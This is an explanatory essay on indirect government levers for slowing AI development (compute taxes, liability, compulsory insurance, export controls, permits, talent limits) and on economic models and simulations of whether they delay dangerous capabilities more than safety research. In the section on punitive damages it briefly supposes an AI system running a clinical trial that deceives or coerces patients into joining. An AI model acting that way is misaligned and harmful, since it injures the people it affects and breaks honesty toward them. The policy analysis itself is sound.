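# Indirect ways to slow AI, and whether they delay dangerous capabilities more than safety research

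## The six levers and how to measure whether they favour safety research

Governments can slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) without forbidding companies to build more capable systems. They can tax the computing power that AI companies use, make those companies pay for the harm their systems cause, require them to carry insurance, restrict the export of AI chips, hold back electricity and building permits for data centers, or limit where AI researchers may work. These indirect levers raise the cost or cut the supply of something developers need, or make harm more expensive for them. Most have other official purposes, such as revenue, national security or lower household electricity bills, and any slowing of AI is a side effect.

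Some people would welcome the side effect, because they fear that AI is growing powerful faster than anyone is learning to control it. They want safety research to keep up with capability research, and the same companies do both. Capability research makes the most advanced ("frontier") models more able, through training runs, experiments and the search for better algorithms. Safety research covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and evaluation (testing whether it is dangerous). Both need compute, the computing power of AI chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quotes Anthropic, one of the leading developers, describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development, customers and internal use. A policy that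 shrinks the pool can slow capability research, safety research or both. Whether researchers get more or less safety work done before dangerous systems arrive depends on how much the policy slows each.

### The debate over slowing AI

In December 2022, Katja Grace complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it. Her first guess was that some slowing was probably worth trying. She used "slowing down AI" broadly, to cover a general loss of speed, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, and a halt to some kinds of work until researchers could show they were safe. One method she listed was reducing the compute available for AI through rules on production and trade. She answered the objection that nobody can hold back a valuable technology by citing cases where societies had done so, including nuclear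 energy, genetically modified food and human cloning.

Grace also listed objections she did not share. One was that safety work may be nearly useless until shortly before dangerous systems exist. In that case, an early delay does no harm but gains little. Another, from the blogger Scott Alexander, was that a slowdown would mostly restrain careful companies and countries and let reckless ones develop advanced AI first.

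Zach Stein-Perlman analysed the question in *Slowing AI*, a sequence of posts he began in April 2023. He wrote that slowing AI is "not monolithic", and he expected some ways of doing it to be great and others to be bad. In his short introduction, *How to think about slowing AI*, he judges a slowdown by how much time it adds before critical systems, how much of that time comes shortly before them, how careful the leading developers are, and how well they can coordinate. One warning in the debate around the sequence was that slowing AI gains very little if it slows alignment research by the same amount.

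In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) had already proposed the constructive version of this idea, which he called differential technological development. It means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. The reference entry *Differential progress* explains that he offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology.

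Extra time does not automatically lead to more safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a race shortens the time researchers have with models at each level of capability, and that fierce competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety. A slowdown gives researchers more time at each level but may leave the competition as fierce as before. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says one of the trickiest problems with any restraint is stopping dangerous work while allowing the alignment research that the extra time is meant for. Most indirect levers cannot separate the two. An electricity tax, for example, is the same per kilowatt-hour for alignment research as for dangerous work.

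### What each lever does to a developer

The levers act on different things. A tax changes the price of compute, export controls and permits change its supply, and talent restrictions change the supply of staff. Liability and insurance change what a developer expects to pay if its systems do harm.

A tax makes each hour of computing more expensive. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) says a company can respond by using less, switching to something the tax does not cover, or passing the cost on to customers, who may then buy less. The effect depends heavily on what is taxed. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, falls on customers' use and largely does not affect the training of new models. A tax on purchases of data center compute also affects training, but a company can avoid it by building its own data centers unless the tax covers internal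 use. A tax on the electricity and water that data centers consume covers all of these uses, along with much computing unrelated to AI. Taxes on data centers also give companies a reason to move their computing to another state or country, a form of leakage.

Liability rules determine when a developer must compensate people its system has harmed. A negligence rule makes it pay only if it was careless, while strict liability makes it pay even if it took every reasonable care. A developer that expects to pay may test for longer, release later or spend more on safety research, and it will tend to choose whichever costs it least. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models how the threat of paying for smaller disasters deters a developer from releasing an unsafe system that could also cause one too large for any court to deal with afterwards. But *Spreading the Risk of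 Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a study of AI in legal work, cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that a firm that cannot pay in full, which lawyers call judgment-proof, will ignore any liability beyond its assets. The study also warns that uncertainty about a new technology can make firms too cautious to experiment. Someone who wants AI to slow down might count that as a benefit, provided the firms don't give up safety experiments.

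An insurance requirement makes the developer buy cover for such harm, so an outside company has its own money at stake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that an insurer can charge riskier firms more, monitor them, leave them to bear part of each loss, or refuse cover to those that ignore set safety practices. Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a firm that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. The paper concludes that insurance could reduce harm from frontier AI, but only under a narrow mandate that covers catastrophic risks, encourages a specialised insurer and bars developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which did not fund the paper but has an obvious interest in its conclusion.

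Export controls stop chipmakers from selling advanced chips to buyers in particular countries. Developers there must rely on older chips, smuggled chips or computing rented abroad, while their competitors in the exporting country lose nothing directly. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past algorithmic advances had needed and concluded that American controls were unlikely to slow such advances in rival states.

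Controls on energy and building permits limit new computing capacity but leave existing capacity running. A data center needs land, planning permission and a grid connection, and an authority can block it by refusing any of these. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, objects to moratoriums on data centers because they restrict everyday use of AI as much as research, and because they also affect specialised scientific systems that pose little risk, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

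Talent restrictions limit who may work for whom. A government can refuse visas to foreign researchers or forbid its own citizens from joining laboratories abroad. Affected developers then have fewer people to design and interpret experiments, unless they hire elsewhere, open foreign offices or give more of the work to AI agents. A researcher turned away by one country may well do the same work in another, which can help a rival developer.

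### Caps and pauses

Direct measures limit a named activity. A training cap limits the compute in a single training run, and a pause stops some class of training for a time. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another of Gan's papers, describes restrictions that also direct compute to safety research. One design, compute floors, would reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research. In the paper's example, these are 70 and 25 percent, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. In another design, developers would stop capability research and move the freed compute to safety research.

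With an indirect lever, the developer's managers decide what to cut. If chips become a fifth more expensive, a company may cut its safety team first or last. Governments also know less in advance about how much an indirect lever will slow AI. Calero notes that a cap fixes the quantity of compute but leaves its economic cost uncertain, while a tax roughly fixes the cost but leaves the quantity uncertain. Calero adds that a fixed tax becomes less effective at slowing AI as AI becomes more valuable, because companies will pay more for compute.

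The two groups overlap. Liability can work much like a tax, as Calero observes, and a strict enough licensing rule works like a cap. His own proposal combines a cap on all the compute a company uses for research and development with a rising tax below the cap. He prefers to target this total rather than single training runs because final training runs use only about a tenth of it. That figure comes from one estimate for one company in one year.

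### Delay and the safety ratio

Delay is the number of months by which a lever postpones a capability milestone. Gan likewise compares the date when a developer reaches a given level of capability with the date when it would have reached that level at full speed. The milestone has to be specific, such as AI that fully automates software engineering, because the same lever may postpone an early milestone by a month and a later one by a year.

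The safety ratio is the amount of safety work researchers complete before that milestone with the lever in place, divided by the amount they would have completed without the lever. A ratio above 1 means the lever favours safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses a similar term, "safety-capabilities ratio", but for whether a piece of research improves safety more than it improves general capabilities.

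Suppose a milestone is 24 months away, and a lever slows capability research to 80 percent of its normal pace. The remaining work then takes 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 months, a delay of six months. Safety researchers also have 30 months instead of 24, but they may be working more slowly too.

| Pace of safety research | Safety work done before the milestone | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 30 months' worth | 1.25 |
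| 90 percent | 27 months' worth | 1.125 |
| 80 percent | 24 months' worth | 1 |
| 70 percent | 21 months' worth | 0.875 |

At 90 percent, safety research comes out three months ahead. At 70 percent the milestone still arrives half a year late, yet researchers have done three months' less safety work by then than if the government had left everything alone. The row at 80 percent is the warning from the 2023 debate in numbers: six more months and no more safety work. While both paces stay constant the original 24 months cancel out, and

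safety ratio = pace of safety research ÷ pace of capability research.

Gan assumes that capability research has an elasticity of one half with respect to compute, so its pace varies with the square root of its compute. Halving the compute then cuts the pace to about 71 percent of its original level. To bring the pace down to 80 percent, a lever must cut compute by 36 percent, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. If safety research loses the same 36 percent, it keeps 90 percent of its pace when its own elasticity is about 0.24, but only 70 percent when that elasticity is about 0.8. Whether a lever that acts on compute favours safety research therefore depends a good deal on which kind of research relies more on compute, and on whether managers spread the cut evenly.

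### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio counts every month of safety work equally, regardless of when it happens or how good it is. In Gan's model, knowledge that researchers gain early is worth more because it lowers the danger at every later stage. Calero expects the best work to come late, when researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones. Whether safety work needs stronger models therefore affects both the size of a delay and its value. Overhang, the stock of unused chips and methods that can speed up progress again once a slowdown ends, also affects both.

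Governments gain time even at a ratio of 1. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) observes that it already takes years to understand a new technology and work out a response, and that rapid progress could push officials into hasty or unenforceable rules. A six-month delay is short compared with that process, but it might be long enough to pass a bill.

Delay also has drawbacks. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares the extra safety knowledge gained at each level of capability with the extra months during which people use models of that level, since every month of use carries some risk. Carlsmith weighs delay against the deaths and disasters that a safe and very capable AI might prevent. He puts the yearly risk of death for a person alive today at about 0.75 percent and the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends civilisation's prospects at 0.1 percent. On those figures, waiting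 another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks is easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

Competitors that a lever does not slow can cancel its benefit. Suppose, in the example above, that a competitor abroad was three months behind and is not slowed. It reaches the milestone in month 27, so the delay shrinks from six months to three. With safety research at 90 percent of its normal pace, the slowed developer has by then done 24.3 months' worth, and the ratio falls from 1.125 to about 1.01. Even that ratio overstates the benefit if the competitor ignores the safety research. Stein-Perlman rated a slowdown by one careful leading laboratory as bad for much the same reason, because it would delay dangerous AI only slightly and less careful developers would end up building it.

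## Economic theory on compute prices, liability and insurance

When a compute tax or a chip shortage raises the price of compute, a developer decides how much less to buy and what to cut. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models that decision as a race. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

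### A race for compute

Compute produces performance and safety according to two formulas:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B stand for how productive the developer is at each. β (beta) is the elasticity of performance with respect to compute. If β is 0.5, then 1 percent more compute raises performance by about half a percent. α (alpha) is the corresponding elasticity for safety. θ (theta) describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When θ is 1, a system with 10 percent more performance is about 9 percent less safe unless the developer adds safety compute. When θ is 0, performance does not affect safety. A negative θ would mean that higher-performing systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low for self-driving cars, because few people will buy a car that drives well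 but not safely.

In this model, a developer's safety is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. A safety of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance of not causing one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance, so two developers with equal performance each have a 50 percent chance. The winner takes a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a loss.

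For identical developers, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, substitute the first formula into the second. Safety then depends on safety compute to the power α and on performance compute to the power −θβ. If the developer multiplies both amounts of compute by some factor c, its safety changes by a factor of

c^(α − θβ).

A price rise makes c less than 1, and raising c to a power then gives a result above 1 only if the exponent is negative, so θβ must exceed α. The developer does less safety work but also builds a weaker system that needs less of it, and the second effect must be larger.

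Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1. If the price of compute rises by 25 percent and developers keep spending the same amount on each use, they can afford 80 percent as much compute as before, and performance falls by about 11 percent. The effect on safety depends on θ.

| θ | Effect of less safety compute | Effect of weaker systems | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −11 percent | +18 percent | +6 percent |
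| 1 | −11 percent | +12 percent | none |
| 0.5 | −11 percent | +6 percent | −5 percent |

The two effects multiply, so the columns do not sum. For a developer that started at four to one, a 25 percent price rise changes the risk of causing a disaster only slightly, from 20 percent to about 19.1 percent in the top row and about 20.9 percent in the bottom row.

The table assumes that developers cut both uses in the same proportion. In the full model, each developer chooses its split in response to the others, which can change the size of the effect. Jensen and colleagues could not solve this model by hand, so they used a computer to search for the point at which no developer would gain by changing its plans. The α/β rule held in all the cases they tested, but they did not prove it.

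They did not estimate θ either, and they found far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. One study they cite, by Bai and colleagues in 2022, found that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they get bigger. That might put α/β near 1, though training a model to behave well is only one part of safety research. If safety research as a whole needs less compute than capability research, the threshold is lower and expensive compute is more likely to help. If β is 0.5, the two safety-research elasticities from the earlier example, 0.24 and 0.8, give thresholds of about 0.5 and 1.6.

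### Developers that differ

Many indirect measures, such as export controls and national taxes, raise costs for some developers but not others. Jensen and colleagues examined unequal prices by giving a discount to one developer at a time.

A large enough discount on compute for one developer can reduce the risk of disaster to any desired level. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. A moderate discount can increase the risk, because it encourages the favoured developer to race while its competitor cuts back on safety to keep up.

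The effect of a discount also depends on which developer gets it. In one comparison, one of two developers was twice as productive at raising performance, and a discount halved the price. When θ was moderately high, giving the discount to the leader was safer than giving it to the laggard or to both, because a leader that is well ahead has room to be careful, but loses it if the laggard catches up and has a strong incentive to take risks. At still higher values, it was safest to give neither developer a discount. When θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, a discount for the leader did more harm than one for the laggard, because the laggard responded to the leader's discount by cutting corners.

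By the same reasoning, chip controls that hold back the country in second place could make the leader more careful, while a domestic tax that falls only on the leader could make the race closer and more dangerous. The comparison is loose, because neither policy makes compute cheaper for anyone, but it suggests that two policies with the same effect on the average price of compute could have opposite effects on safety.

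In the model, it is best to give the more careful developer a discount on compute if only the winner can cause a disaster and its competitor thinks safety is trivially easy. This is often not the best choice if the careful developer is simply the one that would lose more from a disaster. A discount for that developer pushes the reckless one to take more risks. Discounting the reckless developer's compute instead relieves some of the pressure on it, and the careful developer does not increase its own risk-taking as much in response. Jensen concludes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the paper, that price changes alone do not look especially promising. He thinks a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

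### Time, staff and the number of competitors

In the race model, developers choose only once, and expensive compute makes their final systems weaker but does not delay them. The model has no timeline, which seriously limits its use for estimating how much safety work researchers finish before a given milestone.

If developers instead keep going until they reach a fixed level of performance, the resulting system is equally capable with or without the price rise, so θ no longer matters. If managers keep the same split between safety and capabilities research, and both slow in proportion, the safety ratio is 1, as in the earlier example. It rises above 1 only if managers protect safety's share or if researchers can use the extra months to make progress that doesn't depend on compute.

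Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include time but make the opposite simplification, assuming that safety advances at a fixed rate, whatever developers spend. The danger in their model grows as capabilities move further ahead of safety, so any slowing of capability research helps safety by assumption. They ask whether two firms would slow down by themselves. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make this more likely, but the firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

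Compute is also the only input in Jensen's race. Jensen and colleagues chose it partly because a company can adjust its stock of machines more easily than its staff. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and human expertise as inputs too. It points out that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much compute and data as was already available. If chips are expensive, a developer could therefore hire more people to look for better algorithms. This would shorten the delay, and it would do nothing for safety if the new staff all worked on capabilities.

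Finally, Jensen's model assumes that nobody can join the race or drop out of it, although a high price could well drive out smaller developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more fragmented industry puts a larger share of a fixed pool of resources into speed. If so, a tax that left fewer competitors might favour safety in a way the model doesn't capture. The effect would also depend on who left, and a small company that does mostly safety research may be among the first to go.

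### Care and activity

Liability would affect the same race by changing the loss that a developer bears after a disaster. A larger loss gives the developer more reason to buy safety compute and, if θ is positive, less reason to pursue performance. It therefore raises safety even when θ is below α/β. In practice, the size of the loss depends on the liability rule and on how much the developer can pay.

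*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two main liability rules, and the comparison depends on the distinction between care and activity. A motorist's care includes how slowly he drives, and his activity is how often he drives. An AI developer's care would include evaluation and safety research, and its activity the number of models it trains and releases.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a later survey, gives a short proof that strict liability and negligence lead to the same care but different levels of activity. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that care, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the injurer pays both terms, so it chooses this level on its own. Under negligence the injurer owes nothing once it has taken the care that the court requires, so if the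 court requires the best level, the injurer takes exactly that much care.

But careful people still cause accidents. The injurer pays for these under strict liability, while the victims bear the losses under negligence. Suppose proper care costs a developer $150 million per model and still leaves an expected harm of $500 million. Under strict liability, the developer will release only models worth more than $650 million to it, but under negligence it will release any worth more than $150 million, including many that do more harm than good. Strict liability should therefore delay AI more, without making developers less careful with each model.

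Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, a similar precaution might be how seriously staff follow up a strange result during training. A court can hardly set a standard for this, so negligence gives the developer no reason to do it well.

The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that to win a negligence case in the United States, people harmed by AI would also have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. Courts do not accept "don't build it" as such a precaution, so Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to some harms from AI, as courts already do for unusually dangerous activities. He expects developers to respond by investing more in alignment and by training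 and releasing new systems more slowly.

Theory supports both predictions, but the second needs a qualification. Most harm that leads to a lawsuit will happen after release, so a developer can reduce its liability by keeping a model private while continuing capability research. Liability may then delay internal milestones much less than public releases. It will still delay those milestones if the company needs revenue from releases to pay for research.

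The effect also depends on whether the developer or its customers pay for the AI's mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a language-model provider that sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The businesses pay for the chatbot's mistakes, and the provider gains from greater safety only through the fees it can charge. It may invest too little in safety because the fees do not capture the whole benefit. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, which developers can reduce with more training data, but not catastrophes.

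### Damages that a developer cannot pay

The analysis so far assumes that the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what happens when it cannot. His example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the company can lose only $100 million, so it may build a plant that it should not build and spend too little on making it safe.

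The same thing can happen to an AI developer. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $150 million would cut the chance to half a percent. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $500 million of expected harm. A developer that is liable for the harm and could pay the full $100 billion would save $500 million in expected liability by taking it. One that could pay only $20 billion would save $100 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

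| Developer's assets | Liability rule | Takes the precaution? | Developer's expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Strict liability | Yes | $650 million |
| $100 billion | Negligence | Yes | $150 million |
| $20 billion | Strict liability | No | $200 million |
| $20 billion | Negligence | Yes | $150 million |

Under strict liability, the poorer developer would skip the precaution, because spending $150 million would reduce its expected damages by only $100 million. It would then expect to pay $200 million for a model that imposes $1 billion of expected harm on other people. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees it from liability, which saves $200 million in expected damages, more than the precaution costs. Shavell proved more generally that negligence gives a stronger incentive than strict liability and can bring about proper care even when the injurer's assets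 are smaller than the harm. But in this example, the developer would still skip the precaution if its assets fell below $15 billion.

Strict liability therefore delays rich developers more than negligence does, but they take the same care under either rule. It can lead developers whose possible damages far exceed their assets to take less care than they would under negligence, without delaying them much more.

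Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Weil points out that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. He expects most of the harm from AI to come from such cases. If he is right, a developer will ignore most of the risk it creates, even if it pays in full whenever a court can make it pay.

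Shavell considered several remedies, including requiring a minimum level of assets and making other parties connected to the injurer pay. A recent proposal in Lawfare for "shared residual liability" takes the second approach. If a frontier developer could not pay all the damages it owed, other frontier developers would share the rest, which would give them a reason to monitor one another.

### Charging for near misses

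Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind that points to a catastrophic risk, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. Because the system's misalignment could have shown itself in a more harmful way, Weil wants the developer to pay for that risk as well as for the patients' illness.

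In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for the punitive damages due to each victim:

punitive damages = N × (victim's loss ÷ total compensable loss) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages, estimated as of when the developer trained or released the system. If the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, N would include a millionth of the value of avoiding extinction. E_P measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

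Suppose N is $1 billion and victims have lost $20 million in total. A patient who lost $2 million, a tenth of the total, would receive $100 million in punitive damages if precautions against the injury would have reduced the catastrophic risk by an average amount. If they would have reduced it by only half as much, the award would be $50 million.

The formula gives developers little reason to prevent only the embarrassing incidents. If they halve the compensable losses and leave N alone, each remaining victim gets a larger share and total punitive damages stay the same. To reduce that total, they must reduce the catastrophic risk or eliminate compensable incidents altogether. The second option is a weakness in the scheme. In the discussion below his post, Weil accepts that developers might suppress warning signs without making catastrophe much less likely, and that his scheme would do little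 if developers expected few near misses.

It would, however, create demand for evaluation. To estimate N, Weil proposes that evaluators consider each route to catastrophe, test whether a system could take it, and estimate how likely the system would be to do so. Developers would want this information before releasing a model, and courts would want it afterwards. In a reply to critics published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that it is very hard to estimate the risk of a disaster that has not happened. He answers that any attempt to reduce AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly. That is true, but few of those attempts require a jury to put a dollar figure on the risk.

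The law would also have to change. American courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make this change. With a statute, developers would also know their liability before the first case, which matters if AI advances faster than lawsuits do.

### Premiums as incentives

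Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. The requirement would apply before training as well as before release, so it could delay capability research directly. A developer that could not find an affordable policy would have to wait or change its plans. If no insurer would sell a policy, the requirement would amount to a ban.

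Requiring insurance matters because a developer with few assets has little reason to buy it. Part of the premium would pay for damages that the developer could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. In Shavell's 1986 model, an injurer that cares only about its average profit and cannot pay the full damages never buys insurance voluntarily.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses an example to show how compulsory insurance affects whether people take up a risky activity and how careful they are. A person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so he is less likely to take up the activity. If the insurer can also see how careful he is, it will lower his premium by $500 when he reduces the chance of an accident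 by a tenth of a percentage point. Without insurance, that reduction would be worth only $100 to him.

If the insurer cannot see how careful the insured party is, the premium still discourages the activity, but moral hazard makes the insured party less careful. Paying the premium also leaves that party with fewer assets to lose. Shavell showed in 1986 that compulsory full cover leads to no care at all under these conditions.

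As far as safety is concerned, a flat premium is therefore only a tax, and whether it slows AI development depends on how it is charged. In Tsoy's model, businesses use a language model less when they pay for each token, while a fixed subscription does not affect how much they use it. A premium that rises with the compute a developer uses would likewise discourage each extra training run, but a fixed annual premium would not unless it were high enough to drive the developer out of business or leave it short of cash. Under either kind of premium, managers could cut safety research to pay for it.

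An insurance premium starts to favour safety when it depends on evidence of safety. Suppose a developer pays $400 million a year for insurance, and good results from an independent evaluation would reduce this to $300 million. The developer could then justify spending up to $100 million a year on the evaluation and the safety work needed to pass it. The insurer also has a reason to pay for better tests, because it loses money if it charges a dangerous developer too little.

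Insurance would help some kinds of safety work more than others. Shavell observed that an insurer can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. An AI insurer could similarly check test results and security measures. It would find it harder to judge whether a speculative interpretability project will produce useful results in five years, so such a project might earn no discount. Premiums would then shift money towards evaluation and away from longer-term alignment research.

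Another reason developers do too little safety research, according to Trout, is that it is expensive to start and much of the benefit goes to competitors. He recommends a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers) and the only one serving the few major developers. Such an insurer would gain from research that made any of its customers safer, so it could have reason to fund work that none of them would fund alone. This is less likely if several insurers compete. Trout cites critics who found that insurers in other industries had underpriced risks to win business, encouraged box-ticking, and helped customers hide information.

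### Developers who underestimate the risk

The threat of damages deters people only if they think the harm might happen. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that believes its system is safer than the rest of society thinks. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or test it on a limited number of users first, and it can withdraw the system later if the results are bad.

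A tax equal to the actual harm, which is economically equivalent to strict liability, would lead a developer to test and release as it should if everyone agreed about the risk. It fails if the developer is more optimistic than society. Suppose society expects a system to cause $1 billion of harm, the developer expects $100 million, and the release is worth $400 million to the developer. The developer will release the system because it expects to pay only $100 million in tax.

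A regulator could instead tax developers in advance for the harm it expects. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this would work if the regulator also knew how much harm each developer expected and could adjust the tax to match. But the adjusted tax is higher for optimists, so developers would pretend to be more worried than they are.

Without that knowledge, the regulator can still use an advance tax to get the final release decision right. After the test, it sets the tax at zero for a beneficial system and takes all the revenue from a harmful one. The tax fails at the testing stage, because a single rate makes developers with different beliefs test on different numbers of people, and only one number is best. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer direct rules, under which the regulator limits the number of people in the test, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. These rules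 work whatever the developer believes, and even when it could not pay for all the harm.

The model has one developer and no competitors, and it concerns the release of a system that already exists. It doesn't show whether taxes slow the research that leads to such systems. Optimistic and pessimistic developers would pay the same compute tax per chip.

Compulsory insurance solves part of the problem because the developer must pay a premium in advance, and the premium depends on the insurer's view of the risk. Weil gives this as a reason for requiring insurance when a company's leaders underestimate the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues also include it among the measures that, when developers cannot pay damages in full, can come closer to the best outcome than damages after the event. But the insurer must be less optimistic than the developer and price the policy accordingly, even when a competitor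 charges less.

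## Simulations of how much delay a loss of compute or staff buys

Theory can show whether a tax or a liability rule is likely to slow a developer, but not by how many months. To estimate the delay, researchers simulate how compute and staff produce more capable AI, then rerun the simulation with less of either and compare the dates when AI reaches a given capability. Most of these simulations began as forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Unlike Gan's models, they leave out safety research, so they can estimate the delay but not the safety ratio.

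### From compute growth to capability growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by "time horizon". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour has a time horizon of one hour at 50 percent reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

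Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used for training. A is the quality of the algorithms, and doubling it has the same effect as doubling the training compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress, which depends on E, the compute used for experiments. λ (lambda) describes how much it helps to run more experiments. β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and is unrelated to the β in Jensen's race.

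Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. When experiment compute grows quickly, the top of this fraction pulls ahead and algorithms improve faster. Better algorithms then raise the bottom, until the two grow at the same rate. From then on,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If the developer always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same way, C and E grow equally fast, and

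growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute,

where γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. Capability growth is then proportional to compute growth. If compute starts growing half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so A is fixed. If γ is constant, the logarithm of time horizon plotted against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups of data they compared, over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened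 a little for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 percent. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so 10 percent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by a little over 4 percent.

This is a fairly weak test. Most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and any other theory with a constant γ would have passed too. The researchers also do not consider it decisive.

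They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year, and one that was four years away by four. When the researchers allowed γ to fall as compute grows, the delays became longer, and one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability slipped by seven years instead of two.

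OpenAI's slowdown is a business plan, but the same arithmetic would apply to a government policy that slowed compute growth as much. The forecast dates already look too late, though. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, against about five for a model that Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is rough, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. But if AI can do month-long tasks well before 2029, most of that progress will come before compute growth slows, and the delay will be much shorter than four years.

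### AI that does the research

The second equation has no term for labour, so in the model a shortage of researchers, whether human or AI, never slows progress. The model therefore rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human staff to the calculation, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Halving the growth of both compute and staff would still reduce it by 50 percent, so halving staff growth alone accounts for only about 5 percent. On these figures, a government that wants delay would get much more of it by restricting chips than by restricting researchers. The calculation does not include AI systems that do research, whose numbers could grow far faster than 1.6 times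 a year.

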